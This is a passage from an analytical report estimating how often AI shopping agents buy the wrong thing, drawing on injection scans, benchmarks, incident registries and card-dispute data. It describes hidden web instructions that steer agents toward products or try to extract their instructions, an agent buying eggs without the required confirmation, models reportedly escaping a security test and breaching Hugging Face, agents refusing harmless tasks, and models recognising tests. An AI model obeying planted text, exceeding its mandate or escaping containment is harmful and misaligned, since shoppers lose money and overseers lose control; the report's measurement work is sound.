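| 8 in a million (the crawl average) | 240 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 18 | 30 | 240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 180 | 300 | 2,400 |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, and both compliance rates come from the same study. The published scans don't rule out the bottom row for product pages, because they don't show how often agents open each page. The top row may be too high for an agent that shops only at two or three large retailers that strictly moderate reviews.

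In late 2026, hostile text probably appears on fewer than one in 1,000 of the pages agents read while shopping. At one in 1,000, agents placing 500,000 orders in a day would read about 15,000 planted instructions, and somebody would probably have noticed. This is weak evidence, though, because a steered purchase looks like any other. The rate may also change fast. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns in the spring. Underhill's (2026) *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that by August criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. Agents' orders are also growing, which makes agents a better target.

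### Why most injected responses would not be payments

Most of the hostile text on the web has nothing to do with shopping. These are the main purposes that Khodayari and colleagues identified among all 15,387 injections they confirmed, some of which had more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Injections | What an obedient agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the output | 8,469 | Return random numbers |
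| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Refuse to use the page |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a telltale word in a form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop its task for another |
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | Recommend what the page praises |
| Force a positive review | 502 | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal its instructions or a secret |

No category covered payments. If 1% of hostile instructions asked for money, which is again a guess, the 2.4 injected responses per million purchases would include 0.024 payment attempts, or about one per 40 million purchases. For an attempt to succeed, the agent would need access to a payment method, and the shopper or her bank might still stop the transfer. If an instruction only makes the agent return random numbers instead of a monitor, the shopper loses a minute and asks again.

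This mix would change if criminals started to target shoppers. They would have no reason to plant a review under a popular monitor just to get random numbers, so the share of attacks aimed at money would rise along with exposure. The guesses for that share and for exposure therefore can't be varied separately.

Injections that promote a product deserve more attention than those that attempt theft. They made up about 7% of the injections and are well suited to shopping agents, whose job is to recommend products. If a seller's hidden text persuades the agent to prefer his monitor, the shopper approves an order that goes through the ordinary checkout. The bank sees a normal payment, and a safeguard that checks for strange transfers would not flag it. The shopper may even like the monitor, and only repeating her request without the hidden text would show that it had changed the agent's choice.

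## How often agents buy wrongly when nobody attacks them

An agent can also buy the wrong thing when the shop is honest and nobody attacks the agent. In tests published since 2025, failure rates ranged from zero in 54 tasks to more than nine in ten. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in what the testers counted as a failure.

### Picking from a page of products

In the simplest tests, the agent only has to choose a product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock shop called ACES, where an agent sees a single page of eight listings based on real Amazon products and picks one. The researchers shuffled the listings and changed their prices, ratings and labels to see what altered the choice.

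When the instructions named a budget, colour or brand, the newest models in the study almost always complied. They did worse when they had to detect a small difference themselves. In one test, the eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. GPT-4.1 picked a more expensive one 9.3% of the time, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so 63.7% of the time. In another test, one listing had a customer rating 0.1 higher than the rest. Failure rates ranged from 0% for two Gemini models to 71.7% for GPT-4o, not much better than the 87.5% expected from picking at random. Some models identified the better offer but rejected it as a display error or a temporary discount.

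All of these models are now out of date, and most of these errors wouldn't count as mis-purchases. A 1% discount on a $25 mousepad is worth 25 cents, and hardly anybody would refuse the purchase over that. When the discount was 10%, GPT-4.1 missed it only 1.2% of the time.

The effect of a listing's position is more worrying. Allouah and colleagues estimate that moving a product from the bottom row to the top would let its seller raise the price by 91% without GPT-4.1 buying it less often, and by 113% for Claude Sonnet 4. An agent with this preference could easily overpay by more than a few cents. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much, and strong position effects remained when the models received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. Checkout protocols that send structured data may therefore not fix the problem. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash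 with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated both sides of a market. Agents for up to 100 invented customers looked for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor among up to 300 invented businesses, whose own agents answered questions and made offers. Every model accepted the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. When the search results grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

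These results can't be read as failure rates. Taking the first offer does no harm if it is as good as the others. Bansal and colleagues combine price and suitability in one score, so the 44% drop could come from many customers overpaying or from fewer customers paying for meals that lacked something they needed.

### When the shopper hasn't said everything

The shopper who wanted a 27-inch monitor never said whether she would accept a refurbished one. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether an agent finds out such unstated preferences before it chooses a product.

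In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) gave seven models 662 tasks based on real Amazon products. All three researchers work for Shopee, an online marketplace. Each task has about ten requirements, spread across the shopper's request, a stored profile and answers the agent gets only by asking. The agent passes if it recommends the intended product or another that meets every requirement.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 57.1% of tasks. But some of its failures were tasks it never finished, and those wouldn't have cost the shopper any money. Subtracting passes from finished tasks gives the share in which each model recommended a wrong product:

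| Model | Passed | Recommended a wrong product | Didn't finish | Wrong share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 52.4% | 0.6% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 58.1% | 2.3% | 59% |

GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had nearly the same pass rate, but GPT-5.4's rate of recommending a wrong product was ten percentage points higher because it almost never gave up. A shopper who dislikes returning things might well prefer Kimi K2.6.

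"Wrong" is a strict label here. GPT-5.4 met 81% of the individual requirements, so many of its wrong products probably missed only one or two, and some shoppers would have accepted them. The models did worst on requirements that weren't in the request. GPT-5.4 met 88% of those in the request, but about 70% of those that were in the shopper's profile or that the shopper gave only when asked. It asked the shopper at least one question in every task, so it missed requirements at least partly because it didn't ask the right question or didn't use the answer properly.

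Agents can also buy too much. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) tested eight fairly small models that anyone can download on 100 general shopping trips each. Another AI model played a customer with a shopping list the agent couldn't see. The agents ended with exactly the right basket on 30% to 57% of trips. Qwen3.5-35B was the best at finding everything the customer wanted, but about one in nine items in its baskets was something the customer hadn't asked for. GPT-OSS made 15% of its additions to the basket before the customer had confirmed them.

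A customer could spot these unwanted items in a basket summary and remove them. A missed budget is also easy to spot. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents use coupons to fill a basket on a stated budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept to the budget in 87.3% of 291 tasks and met every requirement in 50.2%. It therefore missed the budget in about one task in eight, though some budgets were only approximate targets.

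Visa ran a similar test on newer agents, and *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reported the results in Fortune. Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance for a shopper, played by another AI agent, who volunteered only some of her needs. On average the agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, which ran on models from Google and Meta, scored 82%, a Claude agent scored 76%, and an OpenAI agent scored 64%. Visa stands to earn fees from agents' purchases and is building tools for them, so it has an interest both in publicising the problem and in showing that agents are improving.

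Roberts mentions 15 shopping trips per agent, but no whole number of successes out of 15 gives 82%. Fifteen trips for each of the three products would fit, since 37 out of 45 is 82% and 29 out of 45 is 64%. If so, the Wilson intervals are 69% to 91% for the top agents and 50% to 77% for the OpenAI agent. These overlap, so the ranking is uncertain even for these three products. The failures also include trips on which the agent never suggested anything suitable, so the share of wrong purchases must be lower than 43%.

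### Live websites and real payments

On live websites, agents may fail before they can buy the wrong thing. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, including purchases, bookings and job applications, on 144 working websites. A browser extension blocked the final request that would have placed the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, 33.3%, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. A person had completed every task beforehand, so all were possible.

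Many of the failures occurred because websites blocked the agents as bots, or because some agents refused harmless tasks or stopped just before the final step, not because the agents chose badly. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that failures on live sites combine what the agent couldn't do with what the site didn't allow. GPT-5.4's 93.5% failure rate, the highest in this section, may therefore include very few wrong purchases.

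An AI judge decided which attempts had passed, and Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 tasks and the humans passed 13. They disagreed on 23 of the 153 tasks, which is possible only if they never passed the same one. Similar totals therefore don't show that the judge and the humans agreed about which attempts succeeded.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested twelve models, including some of the best available in November 2026, and let them spend real money, though only a few cents per task. The agents bought financial data from simulated sellers, used it to answer a question and filed an expense report. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of the 80 tasks.

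Dishonest sellers were the main challenge in 26 of the tasks, so most failures on those tasks should be counted as scams. The other 54 tasks mainly tested arithmetic and budgeting. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 passed all 54, while GPT-6 Luna passed 34. Across all twelve models, 10.5% of attempts at these 54 tasks failed, and some of the failures were wrong sums or faulty expense reports after a correct purchase.

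This is the best evidence that the strongest agents can now follow precise purchasing instructions. But by the rule of three, a perfect score on 54 tasks is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5.6%, and that limit assumes the tasks were a random sample of what people ask for, which they weren't. Paying a tenth of a cent to look up a share price also involves few of the decisions that buying a monitor does. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the models used and presumably gains if people trust agents with money.

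### The same task more than once

Chen and colleagues ran each model once on each task, so their results can't distinguish an agent that fails one time in ten on every task from one that always fails on the same tenth of tasks. The difference matters to a shopper because she could learn which tasks not to give the second agent, but she couldn't predict the first agent's mistakes.

*BizAgentBench* (2026) measures consistency, though on business tasks rather than shopping. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of its runs, but it completed only 40.0% of tasks three times in a row. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 23%. If the model always got the same result on a given task, it would be 61.3%. The actual figure is between these two, so the model completed some tasks reliably, while its results on others varied from run to run.

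Product recommendations also vary when the same question is repeated. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) asked several AI services the same product questions more than once. ChatGPT's recommendations differed between repeats about as much as they differed from those of Google's AI Overview. The study somewhat overstates the variation because it counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

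Several phones may suit the same person, so a different answer isn't necessarily a worse one. But because answers vary, researchers can't show that a planted review mattered by comparing one choice made with it and one made without it. They have to repeat the request many times under both conditions.

### Trials with real goods

In most of these tests nobody received any goods, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) people did. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100 and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled with one another on Slack, the messaging system the company uses, without checking back with anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and afterwards the employees met to exchange the goods.

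One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes and people couldn't step in later, so he had no chance to stop the purchase. Anthropic found it slightly uncanny that the agent had guessed his taste so well.

If the second snowboard was the only item that someone received but would have refused, the observed rate of mis-purchases was 0.5%, with an exact binomial 95% interval of about 0.01% to 3%. That interval assumes the deals were independent, although each person made several.

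The second assumption is doubtful because Anthropic didn't publish a count of unwanted purchases, though it did ask participants how satisfied they were and how fair the deals seemed. The snowboard is in the report because it was funny. A $5 book that someone regretted buying would probably have been left out. If three more unwanted purchases had gone unreported, the interval would run from about 0.6% to 5.4%.

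The trial also produced evidence about overpaying. Alongside the real market, Anthropic ran three others with the same people but no exchange of goods. In two of these, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less on average for the same item than buyers with Haiku, about 12% of the mean price. That difference is well over the 5% threshold suggested earlier for counting an overpayment as a failure.

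People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as people with Opus rated theirs, and of the 28 participants who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That sample is too small to settle whether people notice the difference, because a 17–11 split would also fit a population in which three-quarters preferred Opus. But an ordinary customer would be even less likely to notice, because she couldn't see all her results side by side as these participants could.

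In an earlier trial, Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small business from its office. Claude mainly sold things on the company's behalf, so its mistakes provide little evidence about agents that buy for a shopper.

Companies' announcements of real purchases are even less informative about failures. Visa (2025) announced in December that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of secure transactions started by agents. To calculate a failure rate, one would also need to know how many transactions the agents had attempted and whether the buyers wanted what they got.

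Journalists have tried shopping agents too. For *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, published by AARP, an American organisation for older people, a writer used OpenAI's Operator to shop for a laptop, flights and groceries. A few errands by one person can reveal how an agent goes wrong, but not how often. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models over 6,156 shopping runs. Manic planted the deal, an obvious fake, so the 37% measures how often agents fall for one particular scam. It is hard to infer from this how agents would do in honest shops, except that the model matters a great deal, since Claude Opus never bought the fake.

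### Why these figures are not field rates

The choice of tasks probably distorts these results the most. In the test by Du and colleagues, the average pass rate across seven models was 51.8% when a request left at most one requirement implicit, and 27.2% when it left three or more. A different mix of these tasks could have produced an overall pass rate anywhere between those two numbers. Nobody outside the companies that run shopping agents knows the mix in ordinary use. If most people ask agents for simple reorders, such as the same printer ink, the real failure rate could be far lower than in any of these benchmarks.

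Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tried to make their tasks realistic by matching the product categories in their mock shop to those of six large retailers. But they matched the number of products on sale, which may be quite different from what people buy or delegate to an agent. They also made sure that the shop always stocked what the customer wanted. Real shoppers sometimes ask for a monitor that doesn't exist at their price, and the agent should then buy nothing. An agent that buys something anyway could still do well in the mock shop.

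Another problem is that simulated customers may be more helpful than real ones. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde noticed that their simulated customer sometimes gave away the exact name of the product after a failed search. They cite an earlier study of simulated retail customers in which switching the AI model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. That is larger than the gap between many of the agents that people compare using these tests.

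The real participants in Project Deal weren't typical shoppers either. They were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they traded with colleagues using money the company had given them. People spending their own money might write more careful instructions and be less amused if an agent bought them a second snowboard. Tests with simulated money have no real buyer to disappoint, so the researcher has to decide in advance what a buyer would have accepted.

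A model may also recognise that it is in a test. The clues are often obvious, such as a shop with exactly eight products or, in the test by Chen and colleagues, sellers called "hoagoa-hub" and "syprir-index". A model that suspects a test might check its work more carefully than it would for a customer, making the measured failure rate too low. It might also take more risks because it assumes the money isn't real. Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Running the same requests in a mock shop and a real one would be a better check, although the two shops would otherwise have to be alike. It isn't clear how much recognising a test changes the results of shopping tests.

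Sampling tasks from real use would fix the most important of these problems. Suppose a company drew 1,000 requests at random from those its customers had sent, removed the personal details and gave them to an agent in a test. The sample would have the right proportions of cheap and expensive items, vague and precise requests, and requests that no shop could satisfy. Researchers could also reweight existing results for each type of task to match that mix. Realistic requests would also give a model fewer clues that it was in a test.

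Purchase histories are easier to get than requests, and Shimizu and colleagues built their benchmark from real purchase and review histories in fashion and hotel booking. But a purchase history records only what someone bought, not the instruction they would have given an agent. Researchers have to invent that instruction, and they may well make it clearer than the buyer's would have been.

Even a perfect sample of requests would leave gaps. When the agent asks a question that the real customer never answered, someone has to make up the reply. Prices and stock will have changed since the request unless the company replays a recorded session. The sample would also include only purchases that people currently trust agents to make, which is right for estimating today's failure rate but a poor guide to the rate once people delegate harder purchases. The test would stop before delivery, so it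 would miss problems the buyer notices only later, such as a grey monitor that looked black in the photograph or an item they already owned.

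## What incident reports and payment disputes can count

Outside a test, a customer who receives the wrong monitor can complain, and someone may record the complaint. Incident databases and card disputes are the biggest collections of such records. Both include only reported failures, so their value depends on how many failures go unreported.

### How a failure becomes a statistic

A failed purchase can appear in a count of agent failures only if the buyer notices and reports it. Whoever receives the report must also keep a record that shows an agent placed the order.

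This invented example follows 10,000 orders that agents placed without permission and 10,000 orders on which they overpaid by $35. Each percentage is a share of the row above.

| Step | Orders without permission | Overpayments |
|---|---|---|
| The failure happens | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The buyer notices | 9,000 (90%) | 500 (5%) |
| The buyer reports it | 3,600 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
| Somebody records the report | 1,800 (50%) | 25 (50%) |
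| The record identifies an agent | 360 (20%) | 5 (20%) |

Unapproved orders and overpayments are equally common, but the final count has 72 times as many unapproved orders. The last step is difficult because a shop that records a return often doesn't know that an agent placed the order.

A change in how disputes are recorded can also look like a change in how often agents fail. If banks started asking every unhappy customer whether an agent had placed the order, the share of records that identify an agent might rise from 20% to 60%. The number of disputes attributed to agents would then triple, even if agents failed no more often than before.

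Dividing the final count by the share of failures that reach it would give the total number of failures. In the example, 3.6% of unapproved orders reach the final count, and 360 divided by 3.6% gives the original 10,000. But nobody has measured these percentages for shopping agents. If the overall share could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, 360 records could come from as few as 3,600 failures or as many as 360,000.

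### The Agent Incident Registry

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, the most careful public list of agent failures, Kumar, HN and colleagues (September 2026) catalogued 487 events that became public from 2022 onwards. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, the press and older incident databases, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. They required each record to have a source they could open and a supporting quotation, and set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

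The registry separates *realised harm*, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. The difference between the routes by which events became public is enormous:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that somebody disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
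| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm appears in 179 of the 202 records from the field, but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues reject reading this share as the chance that an agent does damage, because it reflects what people chose to publish. They have no count of the tasks that agents completed without trouble. NASA attaches a similar warning to its voluntary aviation reports.

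The 24% of records that involved harm is a poor measure of risk because it depends on how many disclosures and demonstrations researchers publish. The tables behind that figure list 336 records. Of these, 242 are disclosures and demonstrations, and three of them involved harm. The other 94 come from the field, and 78 of them involved harm. Even if agents in ordinary use had behaved exactly the same way, the overall share would have been about 15% if researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with similar results, and 83% if they had published none.

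A single publisher can also change the share of records that involve realised harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

A confirmation step may well protect shoppers, but the registry doesn't establish that it does. Realised harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and in only 8% of those about systems that ask for approval. However, the approval group has just 25 records. Of these, 23 are disclosures or demonstrations in which nobody suffered harm, and the two from the field both involved harm.

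The registry has a field for the size of the financial loss, but Kumar and colleagues left it out of their analysis because too few sources gave an amount. They left out whether the action was reversible for the same reason. A shopper would probably ask about those two things first. The counts also don't measure the number of victims, because a campaign that tricked 10,000 shoppers' agents would get one record, the same as a single deleted database.

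Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. This gives them a commercial interest in how dangerous agents look, which could affect which events they looked for and how they labelled them. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there is no measure of whether two people labelling separately would have agreed. Still, they are cautious about their numbers. The registry's public page, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), tells readers not to use it to rank companies, because "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". Kumar and colleagues also criticise attack-only testing, noting that 92 of their own records don't involve an attacker, while all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test of agents' resistance to planted instructions, do.

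### Other lists of incidents

Incident lists differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database's editors group public reports by event. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The database counts this as one incident with 12 reports.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which works from news articles, has at least four entries that appear to describe the same break-in. According to the earliest, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), nobody stole customer data. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four more platforms and mentioned data theft. Someone counting entries could easily count one break-in as several.

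By autumn 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could have led to harm but didn't, so the total includes experiments. For example, the monitor lists Microsoft's simulated marketplace as a hazard, although no real customer bought anything in it (OECD, *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*, 2025).

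AI also writes the monitor's summaries and explains its classifications, and sometimes goes beyond the evidence. For example, Zscaler found campaigns that used hidden web prompts but documented no customer whose agent had paid. The OECD entry nevertheless classifies the campaigns as an incident with realised harm.

The AI Incident Database is tidier, but its growth partly reflects how hard its editors search for incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new incidents between February and April and another 148 between May and July, a rise of 36%. Many entries in the earlier batch describe older events that turned up in a search of news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe.

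The largest category in that earlier batch was scams and consumer fraud using fake or manipulated media, with 22 incidents. Only seven incidents in the batch involved agents or similar software failing at ordinary work, and none of those involved a purchase. In one, an agent allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop.

Companies can also publish their own failures. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Self-reporting avoids two obstacles to counting failures, because a provider can find failures in its logs that no customer noticed and already knows that an agent was responsible. But the provider also decides which cases to look for and publish. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) concerns break-ins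 at other companies, which are much easier to recognise as incidents than an agent buying a badly chosen monitor. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks the 19 cases came from.

### Documented purchase failures

The best-documented failed purchase happened in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen and had them delivered, for $31.43 in total. Fowler found out about the purchase from a card alert, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

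OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before it bought anything. The company admitted it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, according to a reprint in the NZ Herald. Operator also told Fowler that the total was $19.68, probably because the checkout page of Instacart, the delivery service, obscured some fees. Counting losses from the agent's own summaries would therefore have understated the loss on this order by $11.75.

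The agent exceeded its mandate, and the case passed every stage of the filter for reasons that few customers share. Fowler had card alerts switched on and wrote a newspaper column, and OpenAI answered his questions. An editor then created an entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1028*, which still rests on a single report. Another customer might have kept the eggs without reporting the purchase.

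Other cases are much vaguer. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026) mentions unauthorised card purchases by agents such as OpenClaw, mainly in Taiwan, but names no buyer and gives no amount. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) covers a bot that gave everything it held to a social media user who had asked for a small donation. The mistake was expensive and the payment irreversible, but the bot wasn't buying anything. The duplicate snowboard in Project Deal was a real mistaken purchase, though it happened in a company's trial.

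These lists therefore contain one failed purchase by an agent sold to the public, Operator, with a named buyer (a newspaper columnist), an exact price and an admission from the agent's maker. There must have been other failed purchases, since Operator is unlikely to have made this mistake only once.

### Disputed card payments

Card disputes are a far larger record of purchases that went wrong. In 2025, $34 billion of disputed debit and credit card payments went back to merchants as chargebacks, according to Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a report that Javelin Strategy & Research produced and Mastercard sponsored. Javelin also found that 38% of consumers had disputed at least one payment in the past year.

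The $34 billion covers purchases of every kind, and disputes over agents' purchases would be too small to notice in that total. Suppose agents made 0.2% of all card payments by value, and cardholders disputed those purchases twice as often as the ones people made themselves. The higher dispute rate would add only about $68 million, less than the rounding in "$34 billion".

Card networks sort disputes by what the cardholder says went wrong. Visa, for example, has four broad groups: fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. Consumer disputes cover goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. In Javelin's survey, delivery problems such as missing or incorrect items were the most common reasons for a dispute, closely followed by fraud and payments the cardholder didn't recognise.

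Visa's four dispute groups don't show who or what placed the order, and an agent's mistake may not fit any of them. Suppose the shop's page said the monitor was refurbished, but the agent missed this and ordered it. The shop charged the right amount and sent a monitor that matched its description. The buyer would have to choose the closest complaint, and another buyer with the same problem might choose a different one.

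Networks could also identify some of these payments by their tokens. American Express plans to give verified agents their own payment tokens, so it could count the disputes on those tokens without adding a new category. That count would miss purchases where an agent types a saved card number into a shop's ordinary checkout. Of the agent orders that Forter saw in late November, 80% went through store pages, so a count based on tokens could miss most of them.

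### What the law calls unauthorised

Many of banks' legal duties depend on whether a payment was unauthorised, and an agent's wrong purchase often doesn't count as unauthorised. For American debit cards, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition generally excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Goodwin's lawyers think this exclusion probably covers agents too.

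Under Regulation Z, a credit card charge is authorised if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, even if the payment was authorised. The same wrong order can produce a valid dispute on a credit card but not on a debit card, a difference that PYMNTS noted in its report on the bankers' conference. The number of disputes would change if shoppers moved their agents from debit cards to credit cards, whether or not the agents chose any better.

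Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Lawmakers wrote these rules before shopping agents existed, and it isn't obvious how they apply to an agent that had permission to spend $250 and spent $290. British credit-card customers can claim from the card company for many purchases over £100 if the seller broke the contract or misled them, but this right is little help if the seller did everything right and the agent ordered the wrong thing.

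In November 2026, Wells Fargo told its customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, described this as the general view among banks. A New York enforcement attorney at the conference argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Courts may have to decide who pays, and the lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to cause disputes at the edge of what consumer protection law covers.

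A warning like Wells Fargo's could also reduce the number of disputes even if agents made just as many mistakes. Customers who have read that they are responsible for their agents' purchases may not bother to dispute one.

### Failures without disputes, and disputes without failures

Even a customer with a good claim often has easier options than a dispute, such as keeping the unwanted item, returning it or asking the shop for a refund. Javelin found that when cardholders took a problem to the merchant first, the merchant settled 44% of cases with an explanation and 31% with a refund or replacement. The remaining 25% went on to a chargeback. Dispute counts are especially likely to miss cheap mistakes.

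Disputes can also be false. The industry calls disputes over legitimate payments *friendly fraud*, whether the customer forgot the purchase or wants the goods for free. Merchants have an interest in blaming customers, but the incentives do make false claims easy. Cardholders win about nine in ten disputes. Banks know that customers who lose a dispute tend to use the card less. A fifth of the financial institutions in Javelin's research don't track how many payments each customer disputes.

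Merchants often have little reason to contest a chargeback. Each one costs them $128 on average, including $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal costs. The average direct purchase on Forter's network is $98, so contesting a false claim can cost more than the sale was worth. A customer's winning a dispute therefore isn't good evidence that the purchase went wrong. Agents may make false claims even easier, because a customer who regrets buying an expensive jacket can now say that her agent bought it without permission.

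Dispute counts miss some mis-purchases and include disputes with other causes, and these errors don't cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 purchases, of which 1,000 are mis-purchases, and 50 of those lead to disputes. Another 150 disputes come from merchants' mistakes, stolen cards and false claims. The bank sees 200 disputes, or 0.2% of purchases. The mis-purchase rate is 1%, five times as high, and mis-purchases caused only a quarter of the disputes.

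### Do agents cause more chargebacks?

No one has yet shown that agents' purchases lead to more chargebacks, though people in the payments industry sometimes suggest it and the worry is reasonable. The Paypers reported that Chargebacks911, which sells software for managing disputes, had warned that agents make disputes harder to judge, because fraud systems were trained to recognise human habits and agents shop differently. The warning included no chargeback rate for agents. Chargebacks911 says it processes more than 2.4 billion transactions a year, so it would be well placed to publish a rate if it could tell which purchases agents had made.

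Comparing raw dispute rates could mislead even with good data. Suppose cardholders dispute 0.2% of purchases up to $500 and 0.6% of larger ones, whether a person or an agent places the order. If 2% of people's purchases and 10% of agents' purchases cost more than $500, the overall dispute rates would be 0.21% and 0.24%. Agents would look about 15% worse only because more of their purchases are expensive. The 10% matches what Forter saw this autumn, and the other numbers are invented.

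### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express plans to treat agent errors as a separate kind of claim. It announced protection for agent purchases in April 2026, and Kiplinger's November article describes this as the only such cover from a card provider. On its website, the company promised the protection only "in the future", so it isn't clear when customers could first make a claim.

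The protection applies only to American Express credit cards issued in the United States. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent the company the purchase intent that the customer confirmed. If the purchase departs from that intent, the customer must start a return, if possible, before filing a claim. The company may then cover the full price and other reasonable costs that the mistake caused.

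The claims could still become useful data, because American Express would know how many purchases registered agents had made and how many claims it had accepted. Dividing accepted claims by purchases would give an approximate rate of confirmed agent errors, which no ordinary dispute category can provide.

The rate of accepted claims would understate how often agents buy the wrong thing. A customer who gets a full refund from the shop has nothing left to claim, and the company may refuse claims about vague requests. The rate also leaves out unregistered agents, which may well make more mistakes than agents whose makers took the trouble to register them.

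### What a signed record of consent can prove

Many disputes about agents are about what the customer asked for. In Fortune's example of the unwanted shirt, the retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted an access token that the customer approved weeks earlier and that gave the agent general permission to check out.

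Google's AP2 and Mastercard's consent records are attempts to make that connection. Aashis Luitel's Fortune article describes what a complete system would need. The agent provider would turn the request into specific limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user would approve them before the agent started. The provider would then sign a record tying the limits to her account, the particular agent and the task. Other companies could check the signature before each step, and anyone could later detect changes to the record.

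An investigator with such a record could tell which limits the user approved and whether the order broke them. The shirt would be an easy case, as would a $290 monitor when the record set a maximum of $250.

The order for the refurbished monitor complies with the signed record if that record lists only "27-inch monitor, under $250, returns accepted, delivery by Friday". The signature proves that she approved those words, but not that she read them carefully or that they covered everything she cared about. It also can't show whether a planted review influenced the choice, since the agent could obey the review and stay within every limit. Signed records can therefore help measure departures from the literal instruction, but they can't identify purchases that the user would have refused.

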